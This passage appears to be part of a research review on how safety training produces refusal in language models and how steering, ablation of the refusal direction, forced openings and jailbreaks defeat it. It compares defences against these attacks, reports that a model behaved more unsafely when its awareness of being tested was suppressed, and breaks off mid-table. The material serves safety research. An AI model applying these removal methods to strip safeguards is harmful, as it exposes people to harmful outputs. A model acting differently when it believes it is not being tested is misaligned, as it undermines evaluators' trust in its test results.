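Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (2026) studied base models that refused between 15% and 48% of harmful requests, and found in each one a *circuit*, a connected set of components, with less than 1% of the model's parameters. When run on its own in a separate test, the circuit refused every harmful request, but so would a circuit that refused every request, harmful or not. The stronger result is that with the circuit switched off, the rest of the model refused at most 0.63% of the requests, which is causal evidence that refusal was already concentrated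 in a small part of the model before safety training began.

In OLMo 2 1B, by contrast, Labunets found that the base version hardly refused anything and that ablating the direction computed from it made almost no difference. Model size might matter, since *The Alignment Veto* reports a refusal rate of 20.5% for a base OLMo model with 32 billion weights, although on cultural questions rather than harmful requests. Pretraining data might matter too. Recent web text contains many chatbot replies, including refusals, and a model trained on more of them would presumably learn to refuse before safety training.

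*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, June 2026) examined what safety training adds by comparing seven neurons that affect refusal (single units in the feed-forward networks) before and after the models were turned into assistants. In the Qwen models, the vectors that these neurons add to the residual stream barely changed, with cosine similarities above 0.998. But the difference in the neurons' activity between harmful and harmless prompts grew, by a factor of 4 for one neuron and 1,650 for another. A neuron involved in arithmetic showed no such growth. Steering the refusal neurons changed whether the assistants complied, but in the base models it changed only what the text was about.

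A difference that starts close to zero can grow by a factor like 1,650 and still be modest. A Llama neuron also followed another pattern, in which training rewrote its vector. Liu presents amplification as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

Other comparisons are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that similar structure exists in the later layers before fine-tuning, but without the effect on behaviour. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured the separation between activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.48 as a base model and 8.37 as an assistant. These estimates rest on only 16 pairs of prompts, and both fall outside their own 95% confidence intervals, so the exact ratio is unreliable. The increase is probably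 real, though, because the two intervals (0.52 to 1.63 and 3.64 to 7.95) do not overlap. This is still only a correlation, and the training that produced the assistant also taught it many things besides safety.

The pattern also appears in sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the attention heads behind sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model and the assistant shared nine of their ten most important heads in the later layers and seven of ten in the earlier layers. The assistant's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, partly because the researchers picked the heads that were strongest after training. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), small models that had learned copying tasks went through refusal training. Swapping activations between runs showed that they refused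 using the components that had mattered most for copying. This evidence is causal, but it comes from models far simpler than a chatbot.

### Would more of the same training help?

Most of these explanations fit into one account. Pretraining gives a model harmful knowledge, a representation of harm and, in many cases, some tendency to refuse. Safety training leaves the knowledge in place and strengthens the connection between harm and refusal, mainly at the start of the reply and along a few directions. The training score depends only on text, so it doesn't penalise a connection that steering can easily break.

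The main disagreement is over where the refusal direction comes from. Labunets traces it to repeated openings in the training data, while *SafeEvo* and Liu trace it to pretraining. Both could be right if safety training links an existing signal for harm to a standard opening. In that case, the small OLMo model, which almost never refused at first, would have learned more of its refusal behaviour during safety training than other models did. No one has tested all these ideas on the same model.

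The explanations have different implications for a developer who simply adds more harmful requests paired with refusals:

| If the gap exists because... | More of the same training would probably... |
|---|---|
| Training scores only text | Help only in altered states similar to those the new text produces |
| Harmful knowledge stays in the weights | Leave that knowledge available to anyone who removes the block |
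| A few directions carry refusal | Concentrate refusal further if the wording repeats, or spread it out if the wording varies |
| The first tokens decide | Do little, unless some examples stop partway through a harmful reply |
| Recognising harm and refusing are separate | Improve recognition, which already works well, more than the connection to refusal |
| Training amplifies an existing signal | Strengthen the signal without giving the model a second one to fall back on |

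None of these explanations implies that the gap would close, but two suggest easy changes to the training data: more varied refusals, and examples that stop partway through a harmful reply. Reflection AI already did something close to the second with Beam.

The most direct evidence comes from the successive versions of OLMo 2 1B, which its developers released after each stage of training. The refusal direction was present after the base model was trained on example replies, and it pointed almost the same way after preference training and reinforcement learning. All the versions after the base model refused nearly every harmful request that Labunets tried, but ablating the direction removed substantially more refusals from the later versions than from the one trained only on example replies. The additional training therefore didn't make refusal harder to remove, though it isn't clear that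 it made it easier, because the stages used different data and methods.

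## Which attackers does a steering result tell us about?

A steering result applies directly to anyone who can alter a model's activations. Most users can't, because they can only send text to a company's service. The result is evidence about the risk from these users only if some prompt could make the model do the same thing.

Mishra and colleagues proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, and they argue that success under steering is therefore not evidence of a weakness to prompts. The theorem holds up well, but it supports that conclusion less than it first seems to.

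### Why no prompt matches a steered state

The activations that prompts can produce are scattered points in a continuous space. They take up none of its volume, just as a finite number of points takes up none of the area of a sheet of paper.

Researchers compute steering vectors from the activations of the model they are steering. A random vector would almost never move one prompt's activations exactly onto another's, but the difference between two prompts' activations moves one exactly onto the other. The proof has to show that the vectors people use don't do this.

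It builds on a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that two different prompts almost surely (with probability 1) produce different activations at their last token. They treat the activation as a function of the model's weights. For prompts s and s′, they take the squared distance

h(weights) = |activation(s) − activation(s′)|²

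The functions inside a typical language model are *real-analytic*, a strong kind of smoothness. This means that h is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one for any pair. Training starts from random weights, which have no chance of falling in such a set, and they prove that training doesn't move the weights into it.

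For example, suppose a toy model has a single weight θ, and its activation is θ on prompt A and θ² on prompt B. The two activations are equal only if θ is 0 or 1, and a randomly chosen θ has zero probability of being either.

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument with a steered activation in place of one of the natural ones. In the toy model, a vector that contrasts B with A alone is θ² − θ, and adding it to A gives B for every θ. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two prompts on each side of the contrast. Let prompts C and D have activations θ³ and θ⁴, and contrast B and C with A and D:

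v = (θ² + θ³)/2 − (θ + θ⁴)/2

Adding v to A now gives B only if

θ − θ² + θ³ − θ⁴ = θ(1 − θ)(1 + θ²) = 0

which again leaves only 0 and 1. The chance that a steered state matches any one prompt is therefore zero, and adding up zeros over all prompts still gives zero.

The proof also assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side of the contrast. This is literally false for chat models, because a template puts the same tokens before and after every request. The problem looks fixable, because the assumption is meant to rule out a vector that equals the difference between two particular tokens, and tokens that both sides share cancel out in the subtraction.

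An attacker could still choose a vector to make the steered activation match another prompt's. Mishra and colleagues prove that the two almost surely differ at the next token, so the steered run doesn't keep following the other prompt.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so two different activations could in principle round to the same value. Neither theorem covers this case, but it seems rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons between prompts on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

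### What the experiments add

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. The activation at the first token depends on that token alone, so the algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the same activation. It then keeps that token and moves to the second position.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three chat models with about a billion weights or fewer. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

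This failure was almost inevitable, because the first position has only as many possible activations as the vocabulary has tokens, and steering moves the activation away from the one the actual token produces.

A second finding looks more informative. Even under strong steering, when Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally. They interpret this as a sign that steering causes unnatural changes that no other prompt can reproduce.

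There is a simpler explanation. Let d be the difference between another token's activation and the original one. After steering by v, the squared distances are

to the original token: |v|²

to the other token: |v|² + |d|² − 2v·d

The original stays nearer as long as v·d is less than half of |d|². If v is at right angles to d, this holds at any steering strength. So the result shows that the vector doesn't turn one word into another, which a vector that suppresses refusal was unlikely to do anyway.

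SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To try longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. In Llama-3.2-1B, a few examples had no effect on refusal, but a few dozen overcame it. With more examples, the activations moved further from the steered ones, and the prompt with no examples was the closest match. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering overcome refusal in different ways.

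That may be true, but distance is a crude measure of it. Suppose that steering lowers the component along the refusal direction by 2. The examples also lower it by 2, but their subject matter shifts the activation by 5 at right angles to that direction. The natural activation is then 2 away from the steered one without the examples and 5 away with them, even though the examples give it the same component along the refusal direction as steering does. Comparing those components would be a better test of whether the mechanisms differ.

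### Different activations, same behaviour

The theorem is about internal states, and what matters for safety is the reply. One of Mishra and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how far apart these can be. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a steered reply and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those tokens still didn't match the steered ones. This fits the theorem, and it also demonstrates that a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same state. (The experiment isn't a jailbreak, since the prompt already contained the text.)

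There is a general reason to expect this. For a small change δ in the activation, the change in the model's output is roughly

change in output ≈ Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each part of the output responds to each entry of the activation. Any δ for which Jδ is zero has almost no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that there are so many such changes that infinitely many different steering directions have equivalent effects on behaviour. If the output depended only on the sum of two entries, for example, then adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (5, −3) would all have the same effect. A prompt therefore doesn't have to hit the steered state. It only has to reach one of the many states that lead to the same reply.

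Later layers may also undo part of the mismatch. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that natural activations lie in separate *basins*, regions in which successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones. It proposes that steering works by pushing an activation from one basin into another. If so, a steered model would often end up close to a state that some prompt could produce, though never exactly in it. This can't be true of all steering, since strong steering can turn a model's output into gibberish.

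Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can get, but Akar (2026) tested this in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*. Akar used a computer search to find text that brought a model's activations close to those produced by a vector that makes it reply in German. The match was never exact, but across four small models the text produced German replies to between 86.7% and 100% of 30 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 86.7% with the text and 90.0% with the vector. German is an easy case because anyone can ask for it. Text only partly reproduced the effect of steering against refusal.

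Akar also did the reverse, computing a vector from the changes that the text caused in Gemma's activations. With this vector added, Gemma replied in German to 80% of the prompts. A vector and a text can therefore affect behaviour similarly without being exactly equivalent.

The comparison also shows why a failed search for a prompt proves little. Mishra and colleagues tried several other methods, including one that allowed any input vectors, not just those of real tokens. None reproduced the steered replies. Akar's search over the same kind of input got German replies from two models more than 90% of the time in its better setting. The two searches targeted different behaviours, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each behaviour is to reproduce, but it may also reflect how good each search was.

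Imitating a prompt by steering is easier, at least within a small part of the model. Attention combines information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and carries the value 2, and an added prompt token would have weight 3 and the value 6. Together they have weight 4 and an average value of

(1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5

If steering gives the existing token weight 4 and the value 5, the overall average is the same as if the prompt token were there. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that a suitable steering vector exists under certain conditions. The proof covers a single attention head with the rest of the context held fixed, and the paper doesn't claim that it extends to a whole model. The error grows as the situation departs from the one the vector was made for. The result doesn't conflict with the non-matching theorem, because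 two different states can lead one attention head to the same output.

### Steering as a shift in belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* offers a formula for how the two methods combine. It treats the model as weighing up whether a concept applies, such as whether it should answer as a narcissist. Steering changes how likely the concept is before the model has seen any evidence, and each example in the prompt is a piece of evidence for it:

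log-odds of the concept = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the starting point with no steering and no examples. The values of a, b, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. When α is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

In the formula, steering and examples both add to the log-odds, so one can substitute for the other. If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds start at −6 and N examples add √N. Without steering, the concept becomes more likely than not once the prompt has more than 36 examples. Steering that adds 4 to the log-odds, as much as 16 examples would add, lowers this threshold to 4 examples because they only have to make up the remaining 2.

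In the main tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. The tests covered five personas, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. For steering strengths not used in the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, a close match for a formula with so few constants.

If the same formula holds for refusal, moderate steering that gets a harmful answer has an equivalent in text, provided that enough examples fit in the prompt. They might not fit, because with b = −30 and the other constants unchanged, the prompt would need more than 900 examples.

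Other reasons for caution are that the formula stops working when steering is strong and that steering had no clear effect on some models. The tests also measured only a choice between two short answers. Agreeing with a narcissistic statement requires much less of a model than writing a detailed reply to a harmful request.

Mishra and colleagues reply that steering can't be equivalent to giving the model examples, since it reaches states that no examples produce. That is a fair objection to any claim that the two work the same way internally. But the formula predicts answers, and the model's internal state doesn't change the risk if an attacker gets the same answer either way.

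### Do jailbreaks disable the same thing?

We could learn more about prompt attacks from a steering result if successful jailbreaks changed activations the way steering does. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied four kinds of jailbreak, from hand-written templates to automated searches, in three models. On average, the successful jailbreaks shifted activations against the refusal direction, and by much more than along a comparison direction computed from randomly divided prompts.

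They then repeated the successful jailbreaks while restoring the component along the refusal direction:

h′ = h − (h·r)r + c·r

where c is the average component for the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. This disabled nearly all the attacks of every kind. Yu and colleagues conclude that suppressing this direction is a universal mechanism of jailbreaks, and they went on to use it in a training method.

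The restoration experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Arditi and colleagues showed that adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even to discuss yoga, so restoring it might stop a jailbreak that had worked in a completely different way. But other evidence points to the same mechanism. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that reworded requests that got past a model sharply reduced the activity of its refusal features, while rewordings that the model still refused barely changed it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that jailbreak prompts turn activations away from the refusal direction.

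"Universal" is probably too strong. *HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately and found that one jailbreak suppressed refusal but left the signal for harm intact, while another suppressed both. A third, PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, made the request look harmless while the refusal signal rose. Yu and colleagues had included PAIR among the attacks that suppress refusal. The results probably disagree because the two papers define refusal differently. Yu and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless requests, so it mixes recognising harm with refusing, and a request that merely looks harmless would score low on it.

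If jailbreaks and steering exploit the same weakness, a model that is vulnerable to one should tend to be vulnerable to the other. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible example. After further refusal training, a version of Gemma still complied with 82.0% of requests under one kind of jailbreak, no better than before. It was also more sensitive to ablation than other models trained in the same way. The paper suggests that this model still relied on one dominant refusal pathway, which either kind of attack could suppress.

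This does not hold for every model, since the version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training withstood both text tests but not steering.

A failure under steering is a good reason to search for a prompt with the same effect. The reason is stronger when the vector suppresses refusal directly, since many jailbreaks seem to do that too, and weaker when a random vector happened to work. But the failure doesn't show that someone who can only write prompts can already get the same answers.

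### Who can alter activations?

The people who can steer a model differ in what else they control, and therefore in which safeguards still apply to them.

| Who | Can they alter activations? | What can still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | Yes | Protections in the weights, and gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Someone who steals closed weights | Yes, after the theft | The same, plus security measures before the theft |
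| An employee of the developer | Yes, if their job gives them access | Access limits, logs and approval by colleagues |
| A company that hosts the model | Yes | Contracts and outside checks |
| A customer of a steering service | Within the provider's limits | Filters, limits on steering and loss of the account |
| A user of a text-only service | No | Safety training, filters and loss of the account |

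A *filter* is a separate program, often another AI model, that checks prompts or replies and blocks harmful ones. It can work even when the model's own refusals have failed. If a steered model complies with 91% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5% of the resulting replies, the share that gets through is

0.91 × 0.05 ≈ 4.6%

The 5% figure is invented, and a filter may do better or worse on a steered model's replies than on ordinary ones. The filter also protects only against people who can't switch it off.

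Anyone who downloads a model's weights can steer it. They run the model on their own computer, so they can leave out the filter, delete the system prompt and steer as much as they like without the developer knowing. The only technical barriers left are the ones inside the weights. Steering results therefore apply directly to this group. If researchers can make an open-weight model comply, a competent person who downloads it can too. Some may weaken refusal by accident, because vectors meant to change a model's style can also have that effect.

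Someone who steals a closed model's weights can alter its activations too. Keeping the weights secret limits how many people can exploit the model's weaknesses without making it more robust, and a single theft removes that limit. A stolen model may also be more capable than any open one. The thief still needs suitable hardware to run it, which rules out some people but not a well-funded organisation.

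Employees are harder to place in the table because some of them have to steer models for research. The developer can limit how many people have this access, keep logs and require a second person to approve unusual experiments. Filters help only if internal tools use them. An employee could also add steering to the public version, which would affect every customer. Regular tests of the public service might reveal a strong change, but a mild one that weakened refusals only under jailbreaks would be easy to miss.

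A hosting company runs the model, so it can alter activations even if its customers can't. When it hosts an open-weight model, it can add filters that make the service safer than a download, but these filters restrict only its customers. A developer that licenses closed weights to a host has to rely on the contract and on checks, such as sending test prompts to the service and comparing the replies with those from its own copy.

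Someone who can read a model's activations can't always change them, and steering requires changing them. Nikolaou and colleagues mention leaked caches (stored intermediate results), shared computing systems and interfaces that expose internal states as ways outsiders might obtain activations. Because different prompts produce different activations, someone who obtains a full set from one layer can reconstruct the user's exact prompt, which is a serious privacy problem even if they can't steer the model.

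Customers of a steering service have limited white-box access. The model stays on the provider's computers, but customers choose how to alter it. Korznikov and colleagues had this kind of access when they used Goodfire's public service to get a model to write a scam email. The provider can limit which features customers use and how strongly, although blocking every feature that might weaken refusal would be difficult. A filter that reads the final text is more dependable, because steering doesn't alter the filter. A safety check based on the model's own activations is riskier here, because the customer is changing those activations.

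Someone with a text-only account has none of these options and must find a prompt that works. Their jailbreaks are more likely to work if the company itself steers the model, as in the experiment where steering towards JSON made jailbreaks more successful. Some text-only services let customers fine-tune a model. Those customers can't alter activations directly, but they can change the weights that produce them, so prompt tests alone don't cover what they can do.

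### Why one robustness score isn't enough

Mishra and colleagues recommend measuring a model's weakness to prompts separately from its weakness to white-box interventions. Averaging the specially trained Llama-3-8B's 0% in the text tests and 91% under steering would give 45.5%, which describes neither kind of attacker. A company that offers only text access mainly needs the prompt figure, and one that plans to publish the weights needs the white-box figure.

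The white-box failure rate should include prompt attacks, because anyone who can steer a model can also prompt it. A request counts as a failure if either method gets an answer. For Gemma-3-270M, a forced opening succeeded on 99.3% of requests and steering on 99.0%, so the white-box rate is at least 99.3%. Reporting only the steering result would make the model look slightly safer against an attacker with full access than against one with less.

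Both figures depend on how thoroughly the testers searched, so neither is a guarantee. A poor steering vector can make a fragile model look robust. A report should therefore describe the testers' access and effort, the requests, the scoring, and whether filters were running. The prompt figure should include the effect of filters, because real users face them, but the white-box figure for an open-weight model should not.

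Auditors who do white-box testing still need to test the model with text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which compares the kinds of access auditors can have, argues that black-box access should be the minimum, partly because its results show how a system would behave in practice. A copy of the weights in a laboratory may lack the real service's system prompt and filters, so it could look more or less safe than what customers use.

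But outsiders can measure the white-box figure for a closed model only if the company lets them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it should, because white-box access lets auditors use stronger attacks, study how the model works and fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see how the company trained and deployed the model, including its documentation, data and internal test results, to help them decide what to test. And they want every audit to disclose what access it had, because finding no problems through text alone is weaker evidence than finding none with fuller access.

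Mishra and colleagues cite a test on Claude 4.5 that found unsafe behaviour text-based testing can miss. The model gave almost no unsafe responses in Anthropic's standard safety tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, and in one trial 8% of responses were misaligned. An outside evaluator with only text access could not have run that test.

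Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Such evaluators can learn more about steering if they can alter activations as well as inspect documents and run prompts. Each evaluator with that access is another insider who could misuse it, but companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the company's own systems, so that the weights never leave. Evaluators can publish the compliance rate under steering without much risk, because it doesn't tell anyone how to reproduce it. Publishing the steering vector itself is riskier, since it could help someone who has stolen a closed model's weights.

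## Can a model be trained to keep refusing when its activations are altered?

A model can be trained, up to a point, to keep refusing when its activations are altered. Several methods keep small open-weight models refusing under the kind of alteration the methods were built to resist, sometimes almost perfectly, but most do much worse when the activations are altered in another way. The best recent methods work against more kinds of alteration, but the tests used models with at most 14 billion weights and attackers who adapted only a little to the defence.

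### Training against the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training, which Casper, Sheshadri and colleagues developed in two papers in 2024, pits a search against the training procedure. The search looks for the small disturbance δ that does most to make the model comply, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. With the signs arranged so that a higher loss is worse, the objective that Yu and colleagues write down is

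min over weights of the average, over harmful requests, of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(h + δ) ]

loss(h) = log p(harmful reply | h) − log p(refusal | h)

Here h stands for the activations on the request, and ε limits the length of δ. The inner maximum is the worst case within that limit, and the outer minimum makes it as harmless as possible.

The limit on the disturbance's size, ε, determines whether training covers ablation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful requests had an average component of 2.6 along the refusal direction, harmless ones averaged 0.6, and the model refused above 1.2. If ε is 1, the worst disturbance lowers the harmful average to 1.6, so the model still refuses and training has nothing to correct. Ablation lowers that average to 0, and the model complies. Raising ε to 2.6 would cover ablation, but the worst disturbance would then also lower the harmful average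 to 0, below the harmless average. The model could keep refusing only by using information from outside this direction, which is much harder to learn.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* found that latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B cut compliance after a forced opening from 86.8% to 0.0%, but cut compliance under ablation only from 92.5% to 91.0%.

This may be partly because the training makes refusal more concentrated. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that the refusal signal gathered mainly in two directions, although the disturbances had been expected to scatter it across many. The trained model became somewhat more resistant to vectors computed from other models but less resistant to vectors computed from its own activations. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute these vectors from its activations.

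Training on activations doesn't by itself protect against changes to them. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five reasoning models so that, just before the reply begins, their activations on a disguised harmful request matched those on the plain request. An attacking model that had learned to break each target succeeded almost every time against the undefended versions and almost never against three of the defended ones. Yet subtracting a single direction from the defended models' activations made them comply again. The training had taught them to recognise disguised requests, but it did so through a roughly constant shift in their activations, which someone with white-box access can undo.

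### Training with the refusal direction removed

To defend against ablation, a developer can ablate the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing without it. Yu and colleagues do this in ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training), which removes the direction while the model processes a random share of the harmful requests. ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps because the direction shifts as the weights change. It needs about a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training because it skips the search for δ.

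The paper reports that the defense reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance under ablation from 53.3% to 10.4%. The defended model complied with 7.6% of requests without an attack, so ablation added less than three points. Compliance under ablation fell from 92.8% to 18.8% for Gemma-7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% for Mistral-7B, with almost no loss on MMLU.

The 53.3% is suspiciously low, though. Other researchers get far more out of the undefended Llama-3-8B by ablation, as the table shows.

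| Llama-3-8B, compliance under ablation | Yu and colleagues | *Beyond Surface Alignment* |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.3% | 92.5% |
| More ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 91.0% |
| Direction removed, recomputed during training | 10.4% | 75.8% |
| Direction removed, fixed in advance | not tested | 0.2% |

The columns differ in their requests and judges, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap in results. ReFAT seems to have been tested against a fairly weak form of ablation. The 75.8% is a bad sign for ReFAT, although it comes from a partial replication that copied only ReFAT's recomputed direction.

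Yu and colleagues also argue that ablation approximates the worst possible disturbance, which would make training against it a good general defence. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors and found that it ranked near the top for damage when taken from the last few layers. This is weak evidence, because a vector can do more damage than all 99 and still be far from the worst case. In 4,096 dimensions, the best-aligned of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only about 2.5/√4096 ≈ 0.04 with any given direction.

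The 0.2% in the table is the result for DeepRefusal, the method that *Beyond Surface Alignment* proposes. DeepRefusal computes one refusal direction in advance and removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to recover after the first 20 or so tokens of a harmful reply. The paper reports an overall cut in attack success of about 95%. Adding up its published rates for four models and six attacks gives a cut of about 91%, but that average includes two large failures. The defended Mistral-7B still complied with 73.5% of harmful requests disguised as programming tasks. The defended Llama-2-7B complied with 36.9% of harmful requests under ablation.

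When the researchers ablated the direction computed from the original Llama-2 model, the kind used in training, the defended model's compliance was 0.0%. When they ablated a new direction computed from the defended model, compliance was 36.9%. Training had made the model robust to losing one particular direction, but refusal still depended partly on another that was easy to find.

DeepRefusal's protection also depends sharply on how often training ablates the direction:

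| Probability of ablation in training | Compliance under ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The 3.3% and the earlier 0.2% are for the same setting, so results vary a little between runs or tables. The harmless requests come from tests designed to provoke needless refusals, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Still, there is only a narrow range in which the defence works without noticeably increasing needless refusals.

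*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports more modest success with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART removes the refusal direction from a temporary copy of the model, using the most damaging version of that edit. It then changes the real weights so that the edited copy would be less likely to produce harmful text. Compliance with harmful requests under ablation fell from 93% to 49% for Gemma3-1B and from 99% to 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

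ART's results look worse than DeepRefusal's, but ART was tested more strictly. In its main tests, a request counted as answered if any one of dozens of versions of the attack got an answer. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can keep trying versions in the same way.

### Longer refusals

A developer can also change what refusals look like. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three models on refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request, and then explain why. The training data contained 4,289 harmful requests with these refusals and 5,711 ordinary requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model refused.

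| | Ordinary model, ablated | Longer refusals, ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Some of the refusals may have been incoherent text, since only 89.1% of the ablated Llama's replies were coherent. Even if every incoherent reply was counted as a refusal, removing them would leave a refusal rate of about 82%, far above 20.7%. Ablation also lowered that model's MMLU score by 4.6 points, which a developer would want because it leaves the attacker with a less capable model.

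Abu Shairah and colleagues think that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over more directions. Their measurements in Qwen2.5-1.5B fit this explanation. Ablation shrank the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the ordinary model and by 13% in the defended one. Labunets's finding that varied openings make refusal harder to ablate also fits.

The training may instead have moved refusal to a later point in the reply, where the standard attack doesn't measure activations, without making it much more spread out. The attack measures them just before the reply begins, when an ordinary model is about to refuse. At that point the defended model is about to write a neutral overview, as it might for a harmless question, and it refuses afterward. Both explanations predict the results in the table. Only tests with directions estimated differently could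 separate them, and Abu Shairah and colleagues tested one kind of attack.

### Circuit breakers

*Circuit breakers*, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act directly on the activations a model produces on harmful material. Training pushes these activations towards directions at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can't continue the harmful reply. This doesn't require the model to refuse. Its reply may just become incoherent, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that models with circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish where a user would want a clear refusal.

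The same paper reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 75.4% to 42.8%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because the paper prints identical mathematics and MMLU scores for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, and those scores are close to Mistral's normal ones.

Ablation gave the defended Llama-3-8B a compliance rate of 1.2% when the direction was computed from the defended model itself, but 48.0% when it was computed from the original Llama-3-8B. Circuit breakers had apparently kept the attacker from measuring the direction accurately while leaving much of the old refusal mechanism in place. The pattern was reversed for Llama-2-7B, with 66.0% compliance using the defended model's own direction and 7.9% using the original's. A developer who tests with only one of the two directions can badly overestimate the model's robustness.

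### Removing what the attacker measures

The methods so far mostly leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that an attacker can therefore always compute a new direction. Their defence tries to make that computation useless. For one layer, let m be the average component along the refusal direction and s² the variance of that component. *Separability* is

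d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (s²_harmful + s²_harmless)

If the averages are 2.6 and 0.6 and both variances are 0.5, d is 2²/1 = 4. If training moves the averages to 1.7 and 1.5 and the variances stay the same, d falls to 0.04. Halving all the activations wouldn't change d, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both shrink to a quarter.

Low separability hurts the attacker because a difference of means always includes some error from the particular prompts used. Suppose this error has length 1 and is at right angles to the true difference. If the true difference has length 10, the cosine between it and the attacker's estimate is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995. If training reduces the true difference to 0.5, the cosine falls to 0.5/√1.25 ≈ 0.45. Error then makes up four fifths of the estimate's squared length, so ablating the estimate removes mostly noise.

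The model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones if the difference doesn't show up in their average activations. For example, suppose half the harmful requests have a component of −1, the other half have +1, and harmless ones have 0. The difference between the two averages, d, is then 0, but a later layer can still separate the groups by the size of the component. Brugere and colleagues don't show that their models do exactly this. They add terms to the training loss that preserve the original model's refusals, its helpful answers, and its refusals after a forced opening, but the loss doesn't specify how the model should tell requests apart. At each step, they also train on the prompts that are currently easiest to separate.

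Two other defences use false signals to corrupt the attacker's measurement of refusal. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) replaces the refusal signal with random stand-ins that later layers can decode. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a strong decoy direction, so that the attacker removes the decoy and leaves refusal intact.

### Seven defences against five attacks

Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these defences so far. They applied seven defences to eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights and attacked each resulting model in five ways: plain ablation, ablation that resets the component to a chosen value, ablation of several directions, an automated search over versions of the attack, and forced openings. They repeated the training three times, and most of the attacks three times per trained model.

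The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is a classifier's average score from 0 to 1. The last column is the lowest of three shares: coherent replies, replies that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | Ablation | Ablation with reset | Several directions | Automated search | Forced opening | Usefulness |
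|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
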